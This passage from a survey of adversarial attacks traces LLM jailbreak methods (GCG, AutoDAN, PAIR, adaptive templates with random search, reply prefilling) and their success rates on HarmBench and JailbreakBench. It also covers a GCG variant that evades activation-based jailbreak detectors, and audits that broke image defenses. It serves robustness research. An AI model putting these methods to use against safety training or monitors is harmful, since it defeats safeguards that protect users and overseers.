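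### AutoDAN: a genetic search for readable prompts

GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish, so they are easy to catch with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. When Chao and colleagues replayed stored prompts against Vicuna for JailbreakBench, such a filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%.

*AutoDAN* (2023) presents an automatic search that keeps the prompt readable. It uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of prompts, combines pieces of the better ones, makes some random changes and repeats. The search changes both whole sentences and individual words. It is faster than GCG but still slow. It also did poorly against Llama 2 when the model had a protective system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). *AutoDAN* likens this failure to a vanishing gradient. A genetic algorithm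 doesn't follow gradients, but it also needs some candidates to score noticeably better than others.

### A handwritten template plus random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did without both gradients and an attacker model. All three had worked on Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, and they applied the same idea to text:

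1. Write a template that can hold any harmful request, and rewrite it for models on which it fails.
2. Append a suffix of 25 tokens and change a few neighboring tokens at random. Keep the change if it raises the probability of a chosen first word that signals compliance. Repeat up to 10,000 times.
3. For harder requests, start from a suffix that worked on an easier one. They call this self-transfer.

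They tested the attack on 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues had published with GCG, and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the reply 10 out of 10. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the template alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. The standard template also failed every time against GPT-4o, but a rewritten one succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding random search raised that to 100%.

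Anthropic's interface did not provide token probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude models either with suffixes found on GPT-4 or by writing the start of the model's reply, which the interface allowed. They reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These are worst-case results that depend on repeated tries. The attack on Claude 2.1 used up to 100 restarts, and about 20% of the replies that the judge counted as successful jailbreaks of that model were not. Andriushchenko and colleagues also acknowledge that a reply with a perfect score would not always be useful to an attacker.

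Their most instructive target was R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had adversarially trained against GCG in *HarmBench*. Each GCG attack took about 20 minutes to compute, far too slow to generate new ones throughout training, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, they improved eight of these with five more rounds of GCG, then trained the model to make the compliant opening less likely and a refusal more likely. GCG succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, the lowest rate in their comparison, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2.

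The protection carried over only partly to other attacks. In HarmBench, PAIR succeeded against R2D2 48% of the time and TAP 61%. Andriushchenko and colleagues' usual combination of template, search and self-transfer succeeded only 12% of the time. They reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one format, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a template containing an example of a model complying. That template alone succeeded 90% of the time, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. The HarmBench figures come from different requests and a different judge, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 100%.

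### How HarmBench and JailbreakBench fixed the baselines

GCG was already a common baseline before anyone standardized it. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers on automated attacks, and six of them, including the one that introduced GCG, had tested it. But the ten papers used at least nine different evaluation setups. Changing the number of tokens the model generated before its reply was judged could change the success rate by up to 30%, and there was no standard length across papers.

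HarmBench put 18 attack methods into one code base, including GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. It supplies 510 harmful tasks, including 110 that involve images, and sets aside 100 for tuning. Replies run to 512 tokens. The judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model for most tasks, counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tries to do what was asked, even if its code does not work. This separates a model's willingness from its ability. Each attack did poorly on at least one of the 33 models tested, but no model resisted all the attacks. Within a model family, robustness did not vary consistently with size.

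JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless requests on the same topics to test whether a defense refuses too much. Chao and colleagues standardized the judge and the way models generate replies, and built a public leaderboard on the code of RobustBench, the leaderboard for image defenses. They also store the prompts each attack produced, so others can check or reuse them without repeating the search. Unlike HarmBench, JailbreakBench does not standardize the attack code, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defense to the next.

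The table shows the success rates of the first four attacks in JailbreakBench, all on undefended models. The GCG prompts for the two GPT models were transferred from Vicuna.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

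Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably blocked the handwritten template because it had circulated widely online. Llama 2 resisted the first three attacks, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

The people who built the benchmarks had often also invented the attacks. Zou and Wang, the first two names on the GCG paper, worked on HarmBench, and everyone behind PAIR and the template attack worked on JailbreakBench. This overlap helps explain which attacks became standard, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Anyone who adopted a benchmark got these attacks as baselines, either as code or as stored prompts and published scores.

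Standardization made results comparable within each benchmark, but not between benchmarks. GCG's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 56% in its original paper, when it attacked each request separately. The rate was 31.8% in HarmBench and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues, who built JailbreakBench, attribute their lower figures mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench also stops replies at 150 tokens. The two teams disagree about judges too. HarmBench's judge beat all the others in its own team's comparison, but in JailbreakBench's comparison it agreed with human experts only 78.3% of the time, partly because it flagged many harmless replies.

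### A baseline is not the strongest test

A reference attack can serve as a baseline for comparison or as the strongest available test. A baseline should stay the same from paper to paper, run from public code and have known results on many models. The strongest test has to be adapted to each defense.

GCG and PAIR are good baselines. GCG represents white-box optimization, and PAIR takes little compute and works on any model that answers queries. A new attack that cannot beat GCG or PAIR is probably not worth adopting. But a defense that stops both may still be weak, because neither is the strongest test available. R2D2 looked almost secure when tested with GCG, and PAIR failed on every goal against Llama 2 in JailbreakBench, where the template attack succeeded on 90%.

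Running more baselines helps, but Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a suite as large as HarmBench's can greatly overstate robustness if testers run it unchanged. They found no single method that worked well on every model, and recommend combining several and looking for weaknesses specific to the target. Even the template attack needed a new template for R2D2 and another for GPT-4o. Their strong test is mostly a way of adapting attacks to the target, so it is much weaker when a benchmark stores the resulting prompts and others replay them. Chao and colleagues make a similar point about JailbreakBench's own defense results, which come from replaying prompts found on undefended models and so give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

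Newer methods are also better than GCG at its own task, lowering the token-forcing loss. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 earlier white-box methods, most of them descendants of GCG, using the same suffix length and amount of computation for each. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best of the 33 methods, a GCG variant called I-GCG, got 47.5% of 40 new harmful requests past it.

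The researchers then had AI coding agents write and test new attack algorithms in a loop, starting from the code and results of the earlier methods. The best agent-written variant raised the success rate to 80%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, agent-written variants succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method with automatically tuned settings.

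A further experiment tested how much the agents depended on earlier attacks. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to make a small open-weight model produce random strings of tokens. The one given all 33 methods and their results reached a best loss of 0.12, while the one given only GCG reached 2.12. The second agent could still search the internet, where it found one of GCG's successors, so the experiment may understate how much the full set of methods helped. Most of the gains came from recombining parts of published attacks and tuning their settings. The few new ideas mainly helped a stalled search start improving again.

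## Why these attacks lasted and others did not

Most new attacks recombine parts of older ones, so it isn't obvious why a few became standard. Strength is the natural explanation, but adaptability, simplicity, ease of use, a memorable name, good timing and inclusion in software may also have helped. These advantages tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The most useful evidence comes from comparing similar attacks where one became standard and the other didn't.

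### Strength

Strength helps an attack become a standard. Automatic searches for token strings that change a language model's behavior existed before GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues included four of these older methods alongside it in HarmBench. On the models where all five ran, GCG succeeded 54.3% of the time on average, compared with 43.7% for AutoPrompt and between 29% and 31% for the other three (UAT, GBDA and PEZ).

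An attack's strength explains less about whether it stays in use. FGSM did poorly in AttackBench, and so did C&W under the benchmark's limit on computation. The much less familiar PDPGD came second for pixel budgets on ImageNet. Yet *Evasion Attacks* (2026), intended as a comparison that students could reproduce, used FGSM and PGD.

An attack's rank also depends on the test. TAP beat PAIR on average in HarmBench, by 45.2% to 40.7%. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built around categories of US crime, PAIR did much better than TAP on two small open-weight models.

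### 576 attacks from the same parts

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested whether the famous image attacks are special. They took eight known attacks apart and listed the options for each component:

- four loss functions, including one that simply uses the correct label's logit
- three ways of deciding which pixels matter most
- three measures of the size of a change
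- a random starting point, or none
- C&W's change of variables, which keeps pixel values valid, or none
- four optimizers, the rules for taking each step

Every combination is a possible attack, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks. Eight were already known. Sheatsley and colleagues gave the 568 new ones numbers instead of names.

One experiment measured how large a change each attack needed to push an undefended digit classifier below 1% accuracy. It tested 192 attacks for each measure of change.

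| Measure of change | Ranks of known attacks | Best attack of the 192 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, number of changed pixels | JSMA about 30th | 41% less change than JSMA |
| L2, straight-line distance | C&W 69th | 50% less change than C&W |
| L∞, largest change | APGD with DLR 17th, BIM 40th, APGD with cross-entropy 48th, PGD 49th | 8% less change than APGD with DLR |

The known attacks performed better than most, but none ranked first. DeepFool and FAB never pushed accuracy below 1%, even though both achieved most of their reduction in accuracy with very small changes to the input. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the 1% target was a crude test, and then compared attacks over the whole range of budgets.

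None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget, and the rankings changed with the dataset and the model. For L2 attacks on images of digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. Replacing C&W with the attack that ranked first on the ordinary network could therefore have resulted in a poor test of a defense.

The famous attacks seem to be good, familiar choices from a large set of possible attacks. Many others could have served about as well, at least on undefended models, so strength alone can't explain why researchers settled on these.

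### Simple searches with replaceable objectives

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), written five years after C&W appeared at a security conference, Carlini was happiest about the decision to build on gradient descent. Many attacks of the time used clever rules of thumb to choose which pixels to change. These worked on undefended networks, but Carlini argues that they were very hard to turn into tests of a defense. Defended networks are much harder to attack, and a designer who needed all their ingenuity to break an undefended network has none left for adapting the attack.

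Gradient descent needs only a number to improve, and a researcher can change that number to suit the defense. The same is true of GCG. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, used it to attack programs that detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. They kept GCG's search and replaced its loss with

L = (1 − λ) · L_forcing + λ · L_evasion.

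L_forcing is GCG's usual token-forcing loss, L_evasion falls as the prompt looks more harmless to the detector, and λ sets the balance between the two. One target, HiddenDetect, compares the model's activity with a pattern typical of refusals. Zhang and colleagues set it to flag 5% of harmless prompts. Against Llama 2, the modified attack got harmful replies 81% of the time, and got them without being detected 78% of the time. HiddenDetect therefore caught about 4% of the successful attacks, roughly the same rate at which it flagged harmless prompts.

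*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey with a testing tool, describes another replacement, a version of GCG that optimizes over the replies the model is likely to give instead of forcing a fixed opening. This change raised GCG's success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%.

Adaptability helps explain why gradient methods outlasted rules of thumb such as JSMA, but not why PGD overtook C&W, since both can use almost any loss. Carlini attributes that to simplicity, calling PGD "simpler, and as a result, better". C&W used an advanced optimizer, 10,000 steps, 20 rounds of search for the constant c, and the change of variables. Each addition improved results by around 5% in the original tests, but together they made the attack slow and hard to understand. Plain gradient descent, which PGD uses, would have worked well enough.

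Sheatsley and colleagues' results partly support this judgment. The change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 comparisons where it had a statistically significant effect, and most attacks converged within 100 steps. But Adam, the optimizer C&W uses, performed better in about half of its significant comparisons, more than any other optimizer, so some of the complexity was useful.

Simplicity doesn't fully explain which attacks lasted, either. FGSM is simpler than PGD, but its single step makes it too weak to seriously test most defenses. AutoAttack is more complicated than both, yet it became the standard for reporting robustness.

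### Few settings, names and software

AutoAttack is complicated inside but easy to run. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to fixed settings, automatic checks on convergence and a varied set of attacks. Two people testing the same network should get nearly the same result, so it suits a leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

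Carlini regrets not naming the attack now known as C&W. The paper's section on it was headed "Our Three Attacks", with a hidden note in the source file asking for a better title. Carlini and Wagner had called one variant "projected gradient descent" (PGD), the name that Mądry and colleagues later made famous. Carlini thinks PGD deserved to win on technical grounds but that its name helped. A name can't have been essential, though, because other researchers named Carlini and Wagner's attack after its inventors.

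BIM's history makes having a name seem even less important. BIM came before PGD, differs from it only in lacking a random starting point, has its own name and scored slightly higher than plain PGD in AttackBench, yet PGD became the usual reference. One likely reason is that Mądry and colleagues introduced PGD together with a training method that held up and a way of reporting results. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits them with popularizing robust accuracy, defined as accuracy under a PGD attack, so anyone who reported it had to run PGD.

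Software libraries make established attacks easy to use. At least five of the six libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested include FGSM, despite its low score. Their best results for σ-zero, the strongest attack as measured by the number of pixels changed, came from its inventors' own code. But including an attack in a package isn't enough to make it a reference standard. HarmBench supplied UAT, GBDA and PEZ alongside GCG, and they did not become comparably popular. GCG was already a common baseline before HarmBench existed, so the benchmark reinforced a choice researchers had already made.

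### Luck and timing

Timing may matter more than being first. L-BFGS, the original search for adversarial images, did not become a lasting standard, and neither did the token searches that came before GCG. Carlini describes 2016 as ideal because researchers knew enough about adversarial examples to see the problem clearly, but many easy ideas were still unpublished. Deep learning had also just become fashionable, which brought attention to work that resembled earlier studies of simpler models.

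Carlini and Wagner first planned to send their paper to a workshop because the attack seemed so simple. They submitted it to a conference instead, and reviewers rejected it as having "no real insights". By August 2022, according to Carlini, it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. He considers citations a terrible measure of impact. His paper had more citations than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two basic methods of breaking ciphers, though he thinks those papers are about 100 times as important.

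Carlini says skill played some part but writes, "I'd give a majority of the credit to luck". He adds that someone else would have written the paper just as well. If so, luck affected who became famous more than which kind of attack lasted. BIM, C&W and PGD, published within about a year of one another, all rely on repeated gradient steps. This is one researcher's modest account of his own work, but it fits the finding that many similar attacks perform about as well.

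No single explanation covers every case. The lasting attacks were strong when they appeared, and most are searches that researchers can aim at a new target. They were easy to adopt because they were simple or had fixed settings. Among attacks that met those conditions, timing and a link to a popular measure or benchmark probably determined which ones lasted.

### Why an attack can outlive its targets

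A reference attack is usually a search procedure, so researchers can rerun it on newer models. A particular adversarial prompt is only one result of such a search, and a developer may be able to block it.

HarmBench measured how well attacks worked before and after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in 2023. A fixed set of human-written jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June version and 2.8% on the November version. PAIR, which writes new prompts for each model, fell only from 46.8% to 35.0%. Harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded more often after the update, rising from 21.3% to 33.0%, so the model had not become more cautious in general. Suffixes that GCG had found on other models were also fixed, but their success rate rose slightly, from 38.9% to 42.5%. The human-written jailbreaks may have become less effective because they had circulated publicly.

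Attack papers also make narrower claims than defense papers. An attack paper claims that a procedure succeeded against certain models. That result still stands if a later model resists the attack, and someone may change the loss function and try again. A defense paper claims protection against every attack its threat model allows, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a single successful attack within those limits refutes it.

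This helps an attack stay useful but doesn't guarantee it. L-BFGS still finds adversarial examples, but researchers have faster methods.

### What a standard test costs

Some papers from 2026 still use the 2023 jailbreaks. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), which traces how refusals form inside a model, uses GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as examples of different ways a refusal can fail. GCG succeeded less often than the other two and left the model's internal refusal signal almost intact, but a familiar attack is useful in this kind of study even when it is weak.

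A weak reference attack causes more trouble when developers use it to judge defenses. They try many versions of a defense and keep the ones that score well. If the score comes from one attack, they may end up with a defense that works against that attack and little else.

R2D2 is an extreme case. It was trained against GCG but is still vulnerable to PAIR and TAP. Across all of HarmBench's text requests, GCG succeeded against it 5.5% of the time, less often than the same requests with nothing added, which succeeded 14.2% of the time.

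Other defenses have shown similar gaps. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to copies of a prompt, which disrupts GCG's carefully chosen suffixes. In JailbreakBench results reported in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it cut the success rate of stored GCG prompts against Vicuna from 80% to 4%, but lowered the rate for PAIR prompts only from 69% to 55%.

The defense CAT trains a model on small changes to its internal representation of words. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that on Llama 2 CAT lowered the success rate of one reference attack, GCG, from 58.0% to 19.5% but raised that of another, PAIR, from 11.0% to 31.0%.

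Coalson and Hong tested their defense by running GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh on every defended model, using HarmBench's code and default settings, instead of replaying old prompts. The attacks could therefore adapt to each model's new weights, but nobody had rewritten their objectives to exploit the defense's design. On the defended 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, none of the three succeeded more than 3.0% of the time. FlipAttack, a newer method that disguises the wording of a request, succeeded 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0% on the undefended model. A test with only the three older attacks would have missed this remaining weakness.

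A paper can also report a weaker test under a well-known attack's name. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) ran GCG on only 50 prompts because the attack takes so much compute. It shortlisted 32 tokens per position instead of the original 256, and aimed for a single word of agreement, the kind of short target that Zou and colleagues had warned about.

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a detector on an attack labeled "Adaptive", but the prompts came from a dataset that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already published, so the attack was not adapted to this detector.

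Even a faithful run covers only one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varied PAIR's instructions and the number of rounds on two open-weight models. Different versions succeeded on different requests, so together they succeeded on more requests than the best single version did.

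## How image defenses were broken by adaptive attacks

Many of the broken image defenses stopped attacks that follow the gradient without eliminating the adversarial examples themselves. An attacker who worked out why the gradient had become useless could usually recover a workable one with standard techniques.

### How a defense hides the gradient

Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack can then fail even though there are as many harmful changes to the image as before.

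Athalye and colleagues describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. They arise when a defense includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or when it causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one choice may point the wrong way for the next.
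- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as running an image through a network many times before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many factors. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to be of use.

Some researchers mask gradients on purpose, but others do it without noticing and take the failure of their attacks as evidence of robustness.

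### Replacing the gradient of one step

Suppose a defense rounds a pixel's brightness x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest multiple of 0.2. A classifier then outputs "cat" if the rounded value r is above 0.5 and "dog" if it is below. The pixel starts at 0.55, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.06.

Rounding turns 0.55 into 0.6, so the answer is "cat". To change it, PGD needs the slope of the loss L with respect to x, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

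dL/dx = dL/dr × dr/dx

The first factor is negative because lowering r raises the loss for "cat". But r stays at 0.6 for every x between 0.5 and 0.7, so the second factor is zero, which makes the product zero. PGD therefore leaves x at 0.55, and the tester records the pixel as robust.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense to compute the answer but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so the attacker can use r = x as the substitute, which has a slope of 1. The product is now negative, so PGD lowers the pixel. In steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.53, 0.51 and 0.49. The first two values still round to 0.6, but 0.49 rounds to 0.4 and the answer becomes "dog".

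The rounding had given this pixel no protection. Without it, the class would also have changed at 0.5.

The substitute has to resemble the step it replaces. For example, Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Their substitute replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong. When they used the substitute to compute the model's output as well as the gradient, the attack worked far less well on one defense and failed on another.

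### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with random defenses. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws and follows the average:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here f is the classifier and t₁, …, tₙ are n draws of the defense's random transformation. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is +1, but each draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the wrong direction about 42% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, so the direction is wrong only about 2% of the time.

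BPDA can also avoid differentiating through a very long computation by skipping it on the backward pass. Alternatively, the attacker can change what they search over. If a defense replaces every image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search among the generator's images, which the defense should leave unchanged.

### Results that should not happen

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

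- A single step works better than many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger perturbation budget does not make the attack succeed more often.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the success rate to 100%.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), a later audit, found a clear flaw in the evaluation of a defense that combined several networks through error-correcting codes. The defense was reported to keep nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform gray. The classifier can give that image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its true accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The defense's inventors had cited the same results as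 evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that a chain of logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unneeded steps, changed the loss and repeated the attack from several starting points. At a perturbation budget of 0.031, the defense's accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% its inventors had reported.

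### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early example of masking gradients by numerical error. Its inventors trained one network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, then trained a second network the same way to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They then used the second network without the division, which left its logits about T times too large and made gradients round to zero. In their tests on handwritten digits, raising T from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%.

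Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by the distillation temperature T, as in training, before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, a white-box attack made a distilled network assign a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack, although tuned for distilled networks, succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network.

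Carlini and Wagner attacked the defense again with C&W and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed. The temperature had affected the older attack but not the network's robustness.

### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers to take this approach. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the method but not the trained detector.

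Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported even against an attacker unaware of them, largely because the C&W attack was stronger than the attacks the detectors' inventors had used. One detector examined a network's inner layers and caught 99% of examples made by FGSM or JSMA. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of C&W examples and also flagged 28% of normal images.

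The attacker with full knowledge beat all ten detectors. For several of them, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra label, "adversarial", and ran the C&W attack on it. Against two detectors trained on digits, the attack always succeeded and needed changes only 10% to 13% larger than on an undefended network. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness.

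One detector looked for unusual statistical patterns, and the difference it found between normal and adversarial MNIST digits came from a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits have an almost completely black border, which the attacks had slightly brightened. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no border.

The most effective detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from the combined-function attack. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled many of these randomly altered networks at once, adding up their losses much as EOT averages gradients, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes were about five times larger than without the defense, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this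 detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper. They circumvented six completely and one partially, and all seven had masked their gradients.

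The table shows results for four of the seven defenses. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, except against the input transformations, whose inventors had limited the L2 distance instead.

| Defense | What it does | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
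| The same, with adversarial training | Also trains on attacks | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a nearby one that a generative model finds more likely | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding had shown one of the warning signs. Its inventors measured 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, but only 67% when they reused adversarial examples from another network. It also made adversarial training less effective, lowering accuracy at this budget from about 50% to 30%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the drop to training against a weak attack, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

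The inventors of the random resizing defense had tested attacks that covered small, fixed sets of random choices, but called an attack covering many more "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation (EOT) made such an attack possible by sampling from the choices. It reduced accuracy to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

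Another defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. Its inventors had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A sixth method, which its inventors had not meant as a defense, detects adversarial examples by measuring distances between inputs. It kept 5% accuracy under attack.

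Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with a similar one from an image generator. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, so a perfect version of the defense would have had 0% accuracy. The real version did not reproduce those images exactly, which disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

Neither of the two defenses without masked gradients fell below its claims. Both relied on adversarial training.

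### Thirteen defenses after adaptive tests became normal

These audits changed how researchers tested their defenses. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defense papers with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether the newer tests could be trusted.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defenses accepted at three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each illustrating a different idea, and reports results for all of them. Every defense claimed white-box robustness, and the paper tests each one only against the kind of attack it claimed to resist. The paper states that "almost all" of the defense papers had run adaptive tests, but it describes three that had not.

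All thirteen defenses did worse than their inventors had reported. The table shows the six whose changes in accuracy on CIFAR-10 are easiest to compare.

| Defense | Budget | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
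| Mixup inference | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, in two versions | 8/255 | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |

The other seven include a detector for altered speech and a defense against changes to a few pixels. With the speech detector in place, the attacker needed a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, up from 41 without it. Breaking the pixel defense on handwritten digits took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

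Sometimes a defense's inventors had stopped their own attack on it too early. Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the less likely labels, and its inventors had attacked it with only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times brought accuracy down to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

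Twelve of the thirteen teams that built the defenses agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Under these attacks, several defenses were no more robust than an ordinary network, but ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training kept some robustness.

### What two adaptive tests missed

ME-Net deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. The rebuilding step has no usable gradient, so ME-Net's inventors tested it with BPDA, computing gradients as if the whole procedure left the image unchanged. They also restarted the attack several times to account for the randomness.

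Restarts don't solve this problem, because each step in every run still follows the gradient for a single random selection of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues kept BPDA and added EOT, averaging the gradient over 40 random selections at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 15%, compared with 35% under the original attack. When the defense was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

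In the original paper, ME-Net's inventors also designed two attacks specifically for it, and both did much worse than plain BPDA. An attack designed around a defense should do better than a general one, so these results already suggested that the two attacks were badly designed.

Tramèr and colleagues also looked into why their own attack stopped at 15%. When they attacked the underlying classifier without the random deletion and rebuilding, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and rebuilt images had apparently made the classifier somewhat robust.

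*The Odds are Odd*, which proposes a method for detecting adversarial examples, makes a different mistake. It uses EOT but gives the attack the wrong objective. Its detector adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted label's lead over the other labels shrinks. If the lead shrinks a lot, the detector flags the image as adversarial.

Suppose a normal image has a lead of 8, which noise reduces to 7. C&W looks for the smallest possible change, so its images barely cross into the wrong label. Noise might turn a lead of 0 into a deficit of 6. PGD keeps raising the loss and can produce a lead of 30, which noise might reduce to 20. The falls are 1, 6 and 10, so the detector catches both attacks. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one that Tramèr and colleagues describe.)

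The inventors combined PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong answer less sensitive to noise but still gives it an unusually large lead. They reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for an ordinary lead. They picked a normal image of another class and searched for a change that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²,

where z(x′) and z(xₜ) are the logits of the attacked image and the chosen normal image. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they applied EOT to this new objective, the detection rate fell to zero, lower than the rate at which the detector flags normal images.

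Mistakes of both kinds recur elsewhere in the audit. Mixup inference blends each image with several randomly chosen ones, and its original evaluation averaged the finished results of several failed attacks. Averaging the gradients at each step works better because it gives each step a reliable direction. This change reduced accuracy under attack to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network achieved without blending.

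Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each class. Its inventors tested it with an attack that targeted the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of the attack's budget because fooling one detector is enough. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks, but by targeting one class at a time they reduced the accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%.

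### AutoAttack's re-test

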